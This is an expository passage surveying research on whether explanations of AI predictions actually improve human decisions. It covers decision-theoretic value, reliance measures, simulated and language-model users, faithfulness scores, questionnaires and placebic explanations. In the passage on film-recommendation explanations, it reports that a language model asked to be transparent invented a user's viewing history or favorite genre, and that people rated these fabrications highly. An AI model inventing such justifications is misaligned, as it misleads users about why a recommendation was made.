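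They describe two kinds of imperfect agent that an explanation could help. One sees only a blurred version of the features, and might find it easier to connect the explanation with the illness than to connect the scan with it. The other has accurate beliefs but chooses carelessly, and could use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is right. Neither use would help someone who knows nothing about how features or predictions relate to illness. For that person, the explanation would have to state how likely the prediction is to be correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such estimates of uncertainty as part of explainable AI.

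The framework also separates what an explanation reveals by itself from what it could help someone notice. The explanation's independent value is R(Z) − R(∅), and its contextual value is the remainder, R(X) − R(Z). If the hospital's software displayed a red light for pattern A and a green one for pattern B, the independent value would be 0.10, the full possible gain. If it displayed the sentence "heart size matters most" for every patient, the independent value would be zero, since the sentence never varies. The sentence could still be useful, because it might prompt the doctor to look at the heart and recognize pattern A more often.

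The study that analyzed the deepfake data also used these ideas to design an explanation. In an online experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. The researchers disguised two of the six features, the year of remodeling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI model used all six features and another used only the four that people understood. Both had average errors of a little over 14 percent. After people saw the six-feature model's estimate, their average error fell by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with SHAP values, and 6.94 with SHAP values plus highlights on features where the AI had information that people's own guesses lacked.

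Plain SHAP therefore added nothing, and the highlights added about one point. With the four-feature model, where the AI had less to add, people who saw the highlights improved by only 5.31 points. This is a success for the theory, but the test was easy because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, they had built the gap in people's knowledge into the task. Nobody has yet shown that the highlights help where the gap arises naturally.

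### Two experiments reanalyzed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their framework to earlier experiments, including one from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Lai and Tan asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. The model was a simple classifier that added up weights for words, and it correctly classified about 87 percent of the reviews held back for testing.

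People working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. Seeing the model's prediction raised this to 61.9 percent. Adding two similar reviews raised it to 69.7 percent, and adding a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words raised it to 72.5 percent.

In the reanalysis, the behavioral value was 0.10 for heatmaps (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.13), 0.08 for similar reviews (0.04 to 0.11), and 0.07 for heatmaps that highlighted words at random (0.03 to 0.10).

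Random highlights contain no information about how the model reached its verdict, so they seem to have worked by making people more willing to accept it. Lai and Tan found that people followed the verdict 73.4 percent of the time with random heatmaps and 78.7 percent with real ones. Both rates were higher than when people saw the verdict alone. Because the model was much better at the task than they were, almost anything that made them defer to it would have raised their scores. Telling them that the model was about 87 percent accurate, without any explanation, brought their score to 74.6 percent. Even falsely telling them that it was 50 percent accurate led to higher scores than telling them nothing about its accuracy.

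*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes losing points by following the AI too often or too rarely from losing points by following it in the wrong cases. It calculates the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between the ideal agent's score and this one is the loss due to how often participants followed the AI. The remaining gap, between this score and the participants' own, is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A random heatmap can change how often people follow the AI, but it is hard to see how it could help them tell good advice from bad.

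The behavioral value of 0.07 means people did make better decisions, but it isn't evidence that they learned anything from the highlighted words. The real heatmaps did only about 0.03 better than the random ones, and the two intervals overlap. If the model had been worse than its users, the same extra deference would have made their decisions worse.

In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The control group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Across four kinds of explanation, the behavioral values ranged from 0.00 to 0.01 for books and from −0.02 to 0.00 for beer. The explanations reliably made people slightly worse at the task in one condition, which used highlights to show the case for both possible answers about beer reviews.

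Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted this before anyone ran the study, because all but one of the explanations had almost no independent value beyond what people already knew. But they made this claim after seeing the results, and the prediction doesn't strictly follow from the theory, because an explanation without independent value might still have helped people notice something in the review. Still, the calculation gave a reason to expect little from the explanations, which may be enough for a researcher choosing between tasks.

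The ceilings in these analyses are also less firm than they appear. Nearly every review is unique, so an ideal agent fitted to the data could memorize which ones were fake and look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers cluster similar reviews and keep only the groupings that work about equally well on new reviews. They point out that the ceiling is then guaranteed only for people who, like the agent, see the clustered versions. Participants in both experiments read the full reviews, so they could in principle have beaten it.

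### Simulated users

Researchers can screen explanations before recruiting anyone by calculating how well an ideal agent would score with them. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a simulated user for this purpose in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They choose a question with a known answer and assemble thousands of examples, each containing exactly what a participant would see. They then train a separate machine-learning model for each kind of explanation. Each model's accuracy on new examples shows how much that kind of explanation could help someone who learned to read it perfectly.

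In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, with an importance score for each measurement, and had to say whether making it longer would raise its price. After 1,000 training examples, the simulated user was right 99.7 percent of the time with LIME scores, 64.9 percent with SHAP scores and 60.3 percent with no explanation. Real participants, 20 in each condition, were right 69.4 percent of the time with LIME, 41.4 percent with SHAP and 48.6 percent with no explanation. The simulation correctly predicted that people would do best with LIME, but it greatly overestimated how well they would do with it. In pilot studies, several participants had taken a positive score to mean that increasing the measurement would increase the price, a natural but often wrong reading.

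This task also shows where Proposition 1 stops applying. Every example came from a different pricing model, so even a perfectly rational person who sees one table and its price can't tell how that model responds to length. The LIME scores supplied that information.

Which of the two explainers is more useful depends on the task. The ranking reversed when the task was to find a fault in the data used to train a model. The simulated user reached 100 percent with SHAP and 75.9 percent with LIME, and people reached 67.4 percent with SHAP and 48.0 percent with LIME.

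Guo and colleagues object that this method measures the information in an explanation and may miss how the explanation prompts people to use what they already know. For example, a statement that a model is unreliable gives no information about any single case, but it might lead an expert to rely on her own judgment, which could be better than the model's.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared simulated users with professional fraud analysts who had reviewed online purchases in an earlier trial. They measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Simulated users lost 9.7 percent with the fraud model's score alone and between 7.1 and 10.3 percent with three kinds of explanation, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The analysts hadn't benefited from explanations either. Finding no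 difference in either group is weak evidence that the simulation matches the analysts, especially with only 500 test purchases in each condition. On individual purchases, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model alone did.

More recently, researchers have used language models as the stand-ins, since they need no training for the task. *ConSim* (2025), for example, uses them to test explanations built from human-readable concepts. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people, not replace it. A language model may, however, answer from prior knowledge of the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers often made the same predictions as when they also had examples or explanations. A researcher who saw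 no change might wrongly conclude that the explanations were uninformative. *ConSim* hides the names of the answers to guard against this reliance on prior knowledge.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests 14 language models that can also read images against the results of five studies with people. The comparison shows whether the models rank explanations in the same order as people do, which is what someone choosing an explainer needs to know. A model will get the order right if its errors are small compared with the difference between people's average scores. For example, if people do five points better with one explanation than with another, a model that is off by less than two and a half points on each will still rank them correctly. Small differences between explanations, which are common, are therefore the hardest to simulate.

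Guo and colleagues use a stand-in of this kind in their example from research on model internals. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor had to say which model had produced a piece of text, using descriptions of the most active features from a sparse autoencoder. The theoretic value rose until the auditor had three features and then leveled off, so three features contained nearly all the useful information. The behavioral value was zero with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five.

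The auditor, however, was Qwen3-14B, an open language model that had also written the descriptions. The numbers measure how well Qwen reads its own descriptions, and nobody knows whether a human auditor would do better or worse. Also, only the instructions with features told Qwen that it was a security analyst. That can't account for the improvement from one feature to five, but it might account for some of the difference between having features and having none.

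### Whether users must be able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler theory, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its best example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see within seconds whether it hits a wall.

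Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labeling AI that is right only 10 percent of the time, but people can always recognize its correct answers. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would accept those answers, label the rest herself and reach 82 percent accuracy (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82).

To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone, which is called synergy. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no synergy, and in the remaining three, people achieved it just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were published.

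They don't think the type of explanation determines whether a user can verify the AI's answer. Highlighting a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can prove where Einstein was born, but highlighting the cheerful phrases in a film review doesn't prove that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Even in a maze, showing a path can prove that there is a way through but not that there is none, because a path that hits a wall doesn't rule out other paths.

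Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability amounts to usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the state. They argue that Fok and Weld ignore correlations among explanations, predictions and features, which can help a person without proving anything. For example, the doctor who reads that heart size matters most can't verify that a patient is ill, but she biopsies more of the right people.

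This dispute is partly about what counts as success. Fok and Weld want synergy, where a person and a model together outperform either alone, while Guo and colleagues count any improvement over having no explanation. Lai and Tan's heatmaps meet only the second standard, since 72.5 percent is well short of the model's 87. Guo and colleagues seem to be right by this weaker standard, since the highlights in the house-price experiment helped even though they didn't allow anyone to verify a price. But if a bank wants its officers to outperform its model, Fok and Weld's list suggests that it should look for explanations the officers can check.

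The maze also fits Proposition 1. An ideal agent could work out the path from the maze itself, so it would gain nothing from being shown the path. The path is valuable to people because searching for one takes them much longer than checking one.

### What the utility function leaves out

All of these calculations depend on the scores someone assigned to the outcomes. In the biopsy example, suppose that avoiding a biopsy is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, while the explanation, the patients and the doctor's behavior stay the same. Now even patients with pattern A, who have a 70 percent chance of being ill, should not have a biopsy, so telling the patterns apart is worth nothing. The explanation that raised the doctor's score by 0.02 now lowers it by 0.01, because it leads her to do ten more biopsies that she shouldn't.

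When people disagree about utilities, Guo and colleagues suggest taking the lowest value over a range of them. If the range includes every possible threshold for doing a biopsy, the answer for these 100 patients is zero, because some thresholds are so extreme that no scan would change the decision. Trying only the thresholds that doctors consider reasonable would be more informative. As the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6, for instance, the theoretic value falls from 0.15 to 0.05.

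The method also requires that someone can eventually learn the right answer. A bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could therefore calculate the value of an explanation for the loans it made, but would have to guess for the applications it refused.

Some purposes of explanation are hard to express as a score. Fok and Weld limit their theory to the quality of decisions and mention legal compliance and the right to an explanation as separate goals. In the comments on Hullman's post, one reader argued that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use an AI that gives no reasons, even a very accurate one. Explanations might then be worth having because they make people willing to use the tool.

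Another reader imagined an AI counselor that accurately advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The counselor explains that the department mistreats women, and the student enrolls out of indignation. Measured by regret, the explanation made her decision worse, but it gave her information she had good reason to want. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researcher has specified the wrong decision problem.

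When people have a right to contest decisions, part of an explanation's value to them can be measured. A bank could count how many mistaken refusals applicants get overturned with and without an explanation, and treat the difference as the explanation's value. But an applicant whom the bank was right to refuse may also feel entitled to know why, and by this measure telling her would be worth nothing.

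## Measures of usefulness and experiments that test them

A bank could measure what its letters achieve by counting the mistaken refusals that applicants overturn, but this takes months, and someone has to decide which refusals were mistaken. Most researchers use quicker measures, which range from scores that a computer produces in seconds to experiments in which people make decisions with and without an explanation. A quicker measure can replace a slower one only if the two usually rank explanations the same way. Since 2020 several experiments have tested this, mostly with discouraging results.

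### Scores that need no people

The most common computed scores come from deletion tests of faithfulness. Suppose the bank's model puts the applicant's probability of default at 80 percent. Replacing her balance with the average balance lowers this by 35 points, replacing her income lowers it by 15, and replacing her age lowers it by 2. An attribution list that scores the three features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0.99 with those drops, and a list with the scores in reverse order has a correlation of −0.99.

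This is a simple version of faithfulness correlation. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the full version as the correlation between the summed scores of a subset of features and the change in output when those features are set to a baseline value.

Researchers who work with text often use two related scores, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020:

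comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Here *x* is the whole input, *r* is the part that the explanation highlights, and *p* is the probability the model gives to its original output. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the highlighted part changes the output, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the highlighted part alone is enough to produce the output. In the privacy paper, "sufficiency" instead means how reliably two cases with the same explanation get the same output.

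The results of deletion tests depend heavily on what replaces the deleted part. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a test gives better scores to methods that use the same replacement internally. Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* a family of attribution methods that also delete words and measure the change in output. A deletion test of these methods partly repeats the procedure that produced the explanation.

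Scores for single words also can't always show how words work together. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence. The name's presence in both is the important fact, and separate scores for each occurrence can't show it.

Stability, another computed property, measures how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If the applicant's income rises by $50 and the top item on her list changes from balance to age, she would get different advice for almost the same application. But a display that told everyone "account balance matters most" would be perfectly stable, even for people whose balance mattered little. Sparsity counts the features in an explanation, on the assumption that short lists are easier to use. A one-item list scores best, but more than a third of the refused people in the home-equity data described earlier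 needed to change two or more features together.

In a 2023 review, Meike Nauta and colleagues grouped such properties into twelve. Six concern an explanation's content: correctness (faithfulness), completeness, consistency for identical inputs, continuity for similar ones, contrastivity (whether different outputs get different explanations), and the complexity of the features it uses. Compactness, composition and confidence concern its presentation. The remaining three involve the user: context (relevance to the person's needs), coherence with what the person already believes, and controllability. Usefulness belongs mainly under context, which is among the hardest of the twelve to compute. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a common mistake to treat a test of faithfulness as a test of usefulness. Coherence can conflict with correctness when a model has learned to rely on something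 absurd, such as the hospital's name in the cancer images.

### Questionnaires

Asking people what they think of an explanation takes little more effort than computing a score. Robert Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018. People rate how much they agree that an explanation is, for example, satisfying, sufficiently detailed and useful for their goals. Before settling on the wording, Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the candidate questions concerned satisfaction. This check is evidence that the scale measures satisfaction, but not that satisfied people make better decisions.

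Andreas Holzinger and colleagues proposed the System Causability Scale in 2020 with medicine in mind. People rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. Some statements are about the person's own experience, such as whether they needed help to understand the explanations. Others are about things the person may be unable to judge, such as whether the data included all the relevant causal factors. A doctor who doesn't know that the model relied on the hospital's name could sincerely give its explanations full marks.

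### Predicting the model

A simulatability test asks people to predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two versions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In a forward test, people study examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and the model's output for it, and then predict the output for an altered version. For example, a loan officer might see that the model refused an applicant and then predict whether it would still refuse her if she were 40 instead.

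A careless design can easily produce misleading results. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal displayed included the model's predicted probability, so anyone who saw one next to the test question could have read the model's prediction from it. In the forward test, they therefore asked about different inputs from the ones they had explained. They also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the inputs, because otherwise people could do well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

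Colin and colleagues turn such a test into a single number:

Utility-K = P(person predicts the model, after K examples with explanations) / P(person predicts the model, after the same examples without explanations)

In the last of three sessions of one task, people without explanations correctly predicted the model's output 62.9 percent of the time. People who had learned from GradCAM heatmaps did so 84.1 percent of the time, and the ratio of the two figures gives a Utility-K of 1.34. The final score combines the sessions, so a method scores higher if it helps people learn quickly. This "utility" measures only how well people predict the model, which is narrower than how well they do their own tasks.

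Testing one method on one task cost Colin and colleagues about $50. Expense is therefore a weak excuse for skipping such tests when members of the public can take part, but a better one when the participants have to be radiologists.

Even this small effort is unnecessary if a language model replaces the person. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), an evaluator model reads an explanation of how an AI agent behaves and writes five hypotheses about what the agent would do in slightly altered situations, which a computer can check. The score measures precision, or how often the implied predictions come true. It doesn't measure generality, or how much of the agent's behavior the explanation covers, so a sentence that correctly predicts what the agent does in one rare situation would score very well.

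Predicting a model's output is also a different skill from using the model. An officer may be certain that the model will refuse an application but have no idea whether that is the right decision.

### Making the decision

The behavioral value from the previous section compares people's average performance with and without the explanation. That average can improve even when people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, an officer follows 72 of its 80 correct recommendations and 14 of its 20 incorrect ones, so she makes 78 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 78 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the incorrect ones, so she makes 80 correct decisions but catches only two of the model's mistakes instead of six.

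Reliance measures show this by scoring responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. The overreliance rate, the share of wrong advice that the officer follows, has risen from 70 to 90 percent. Which measure matters more depends on what the bank employs officers to do. If their main job is to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have made them worse at it.

Counting agreement can overstate the model's influence, because an officer who agrees with it may have reached the same conclusion on her own. Researchers can check by recording her decision before she sees the recommendation, but that takes more of her time.

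### Computed scores against human performance

Colin and colleagues checked computed scores against their prediction test with 1,150 online participants, six attribution methods and three tasks. In the first task, a model told huskies from wolves using the background instead of the animal. The second task was classifying leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third used everyday photographs, half of which the model had misclassified.

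| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A score of 1 means that people given explanations predicted the model's behavior as well as people without them. GradCAM helped most with the biased model and least with the photographs, where no method helped. A score that depended only on the method could not have predicted both results.

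The faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports a negative correlation between faithfulness and usefulness for the huskies and the leaves. With only six methods, a strong correlation in either direction could arise by chance, so this result does not show that faithful heatmaps are harmful. Colin and colleagues also scored how visually complex each heatmap was and how hard it was to tell what it was pointing at. These scores seemed to predict the failures better than faithfulness did, which suggests that an easily computed measure may need to account for what people can see.

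Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a different kind of score, which is higher when a heatmap highlights the area inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This measures agreement with people more than faithfulness. In the main study, 320 members of the public saw pictures with an AI's label and decided whether the label was right. For GradCAM heatmaps of everyday pictures, the correlation between three such scores and people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22. For GradCAM heatmaps of dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both kinds of picture, it was between −0.12 and 0.07.

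These correlations probably understate the relationship. Each combination of picture and explanation had only about two viewers on average, so accuracy on a single picture was very noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The calculation also used only pictures that the AI had labeled correctly, which excludes the cases where people needed to notice a mistake. A comparison of averages is stronger evidence. Some participants saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. They were right 72.1 percent of the time on everyday pictures, compared with 72.6 percent with GradCAM and 72.4 percent with only the AI's confidence. A heatmap that accurately marks the object may therefore add little, presumably because people can already see where the object is.

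The classifiers in these experiments are far behind today's models. The one Nguyen and colleagues used classified about 73 percent of its standard test correctly. A stronger model would change how much people gain from following it, but it would not obviously make a deletion score a better guide to what people understand.

More recently, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared the usual computed scores for counterfactual explanations with people's ratings of the same explanations. The correlations were generally small and varied between data sets. Combining scores did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings, and adding more scores often made them worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such scores to predict what people will like. The scores might still predict usefulness, but this comparison can't settle that, because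 people's ratings are also only a proxy for usefulness.

### Ratings and predictions against decisions

Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings of explanations predict simulatability. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions about two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student used one of five kinds of explanation and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind the model's output.

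Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, and only two showed a statistically significant improvement. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that showed a similar past case raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 10 points. With 20 comparisons, about one might have come out significant by chance.

One failure shows that an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and an explainer called Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. The students then had to predict the output for a version that began "a teary film". Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict this one.

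The ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation improved predictions. On the income data, an explanation that combined several methods got the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved predictions by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between a fall of 2.9 percentage points and a rise of 5.2. Hase and Bansal note that they haven't shown that there is no relationship, but their figures rule out a strong one, such as ten points of accuracy for each point of rating.

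*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both ratings and prediction tests with real decisions. People saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75 percent of the meals. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates of food or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

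In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with one kind of explanation for half of the meals and the other kind for the other half. The others had either the recommendation alone or no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more when predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
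| Trusted more when deciding | 35% | 65% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the similar plates, while people who made decisions with its help trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. A company that ran only the first experiment would have chosen the similar plates, which its users liked less. If it had instead asked the users in the second experiment which explanation they preferred, it would have chosen the ingredient lists, which left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Prediction accuracy was the same for both explanations, so measuring it would not have revealed this problem.

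The finding about mistakes is based on few questions, because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The average score would also have hidden the difference. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, the figures in the table give 74 percent correct decisions with similar plates and 73 percent with ingredient lists. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, they would make 79 percent correct decisions with ingredient lists and 77 percent with similar plates. The two explanations would be equally useful with an AI that was right about 83 percent of the time. This calculation relies partly on the gap between 78 and 81 percent, which was not statistically significant, but it shows that which explanation is more useful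 can depend on how often the AI is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks differ in how much attention people pay. Predicting an AI's output from its explanation requires reading the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. They found a hint of this by accident when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk may have made them examine the explanations more closely. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but it would be a problem for researchers, because thinking aloud is a standard way to find out how people use software.

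### Explanations that explain nothing

Researchers can check any measure of usefulness with a placebic explanation, which contains nothing that could help users. If the placebic explanation scores as well as a real one, the measure reflects something other than usefulness.

The idea comes from the 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the experimenter had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 percent agreed. Adding "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copying machine, raised this to 93 percent, close to the 94 percent who agreed when the reason was being in a rush. With twenty pages, 24 percent agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none, and 42 percent agreed when the reason was being in a rush. Langer and colleagues concluded that people examine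 a reason only when something gives them cause to. The study measured compliance with a small request, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people find an AI's explanations satisfying.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several later studies that tested empty explanations with AI. In one, an empty explanation increased trust in a healthy-food recommender as much as a real one did. In another, empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. The effect therefore seems to occur in some settings but not all.

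In their own experiment, 189 participants chose the age at which people should start claiming US Social Security, the public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants first practiced on ten cases and saw the best ages after each one. A third of them got no explanation. Another third got placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The rest got a reason they could reuse, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then faced ten new cases without help.

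| Explanation in practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Reusable reason | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The group with reusable reasons did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group with no explanation was less certain, because it was significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy but not for the error itself (p = 0.07). Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the reusable reasons.

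Other ratings were slightly more strongly associated with error. People made smaller errors if they thought the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39) or the explanations had helped them understand (r = −0.32), but these ratings account for only about 15 and 10 percent of the variation in error. Even these correlations may overstate how well the questionnaire measures usefulness. Participants answered it after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus for each case, so they may have been reporting their scores rather than the quality of what they had read. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error (r = −0.07).

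The placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did, contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues had expected. The danger in this experiment was therefore that satisfaction didn't distinguish empty explanations from good ones. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, using a public pension calculator, to teach a fairly simple rule. People might learn less from explanations of a model whose behavior no short rule describes.

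### Ratings of AI-written captions

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied whether a language model could make the charts that explainers produce easier to follow. They gave seven of these charts, including SHAP and LIME plots and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model wrote a caption for each, describing what the chart was and how to read it. All 128 participants saw every chart both with and without its caption.

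The captions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26. Ratings rose more among people with less experience of explanation tools. The gains were slightly larger in an earlier study with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, so the effect on ratings appears reliable.

The cause of the gain in trust is less clear. Truss and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain went along with a gain in perceived understanding. They suggest that the captions may have helped people understand the charts, or that logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities because no participant had to answer a question about what a chart meant. A group with placebic captions, which explain nothing, would have helped, because any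 gain in that group could not have come from real understanding.

Some captions also did more than explain the chart. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to include relevant improvements in accuracy and to present the chart as support for decisions, so it wrote in the circuit board's caption that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. This is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't help anyone read the heatmap. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points, although the differences between the seven charts were not statistically significant.

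The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. If a caption made people trust a wrong prediction more, the higher rating would still count as an improvement. Truss and colleagues recommend adding tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Until someone runs these tests, a company that adopted the captions would have evidence only that users will feel better informed.

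### Language models as raters

Ratings from a language model are even quicker to collect than ratings from people. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate explanations of film recommendations. They compared some of these ratings with those of 216 people, who rated 100 explanations on six qualities, including satisfaction, persuasiveness and whether the explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation.

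Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human raters, with a correlation of 0.41 between its rankings and theirs. Most models agreed poorly with people on the actual scores, though larger models generally did better than small ones. People disagreed with each other far more than the models did. Their agreement about the same kind of explanation was between 0.04 and 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When people have no common opinion, a model can't closely match them all, but it may still match their average.

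The models' average ratings were similar to people's for four of the five kinds of explanation. Both gave their lowest average to the only kind that used the recommender's actual path from a film the user had watched to the film it recommended. People gave it an average of 3.1 out of 5, and the models gave it 2.6.

Participants gave the highest average rating, 3.6, to explanations from a language model that had received no information about the user's tastes or how the recommender worked. The model was still asked to be transparent, and it made up a viewing history or a favorite genre. Participants were judging recommendations for an imaginary viewer, so they were less likely to notice the inventions than someone reading about their own tastes. They may also have preferred these explanations partly for their detail, because the invented explanations were longer, and both people and models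 gave higher ratings to texts that were longer or harder to read.

The models in this comparison, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are much weaker than the best ones now available, and stronger models might imitate people's ratings more closely. That would make them cheaper substitutes for a questionnaire, but they would share its flaw, because a model that imitated people perfectly would also rate the invented viewing history higher.

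Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately and using language models only to narrow the options before a study with people. A streaming service could then avoid testing 18 versions of a message on its customers. But if the service discarded the lowest-rated version first, it could lose the one that described how the recommender had chosen the film.

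## Laboratory experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Most laboratory experiments on explanations resemble the design that Davis and colleagues recommend, in which some people work alone, some see the AI's prediction, and some see the prediction with an explanation.

Leaving out the prediction-only group can make explanations seem much more helpful than they are. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 university students ten visual puzzles, each asking for the picture that completes a pattern. Students working alone solved 24.6 percent. Students who also saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, depending on whether the answer came by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities. The differences among the four kinds of help were not statistically significant.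 If the study had compared only students working alone with students who saw the answer and a written explanation, the explanation would have appeared to raise scores by more than 30 percentage points, even though nearly all of the gain came from seeing the answer.

The comparison also requires both groups to get the same predictions, and Cohen and colleagues didn't quite achieve this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, produced the answers shown with written explanations. DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, produced the answers shown with heatmaps and probabilities. The prediction-only group saw a mixture of the two models' answers. Every group saw six right answers and four wrong ones, but the wrong ones could be on different puzzles for different groups.

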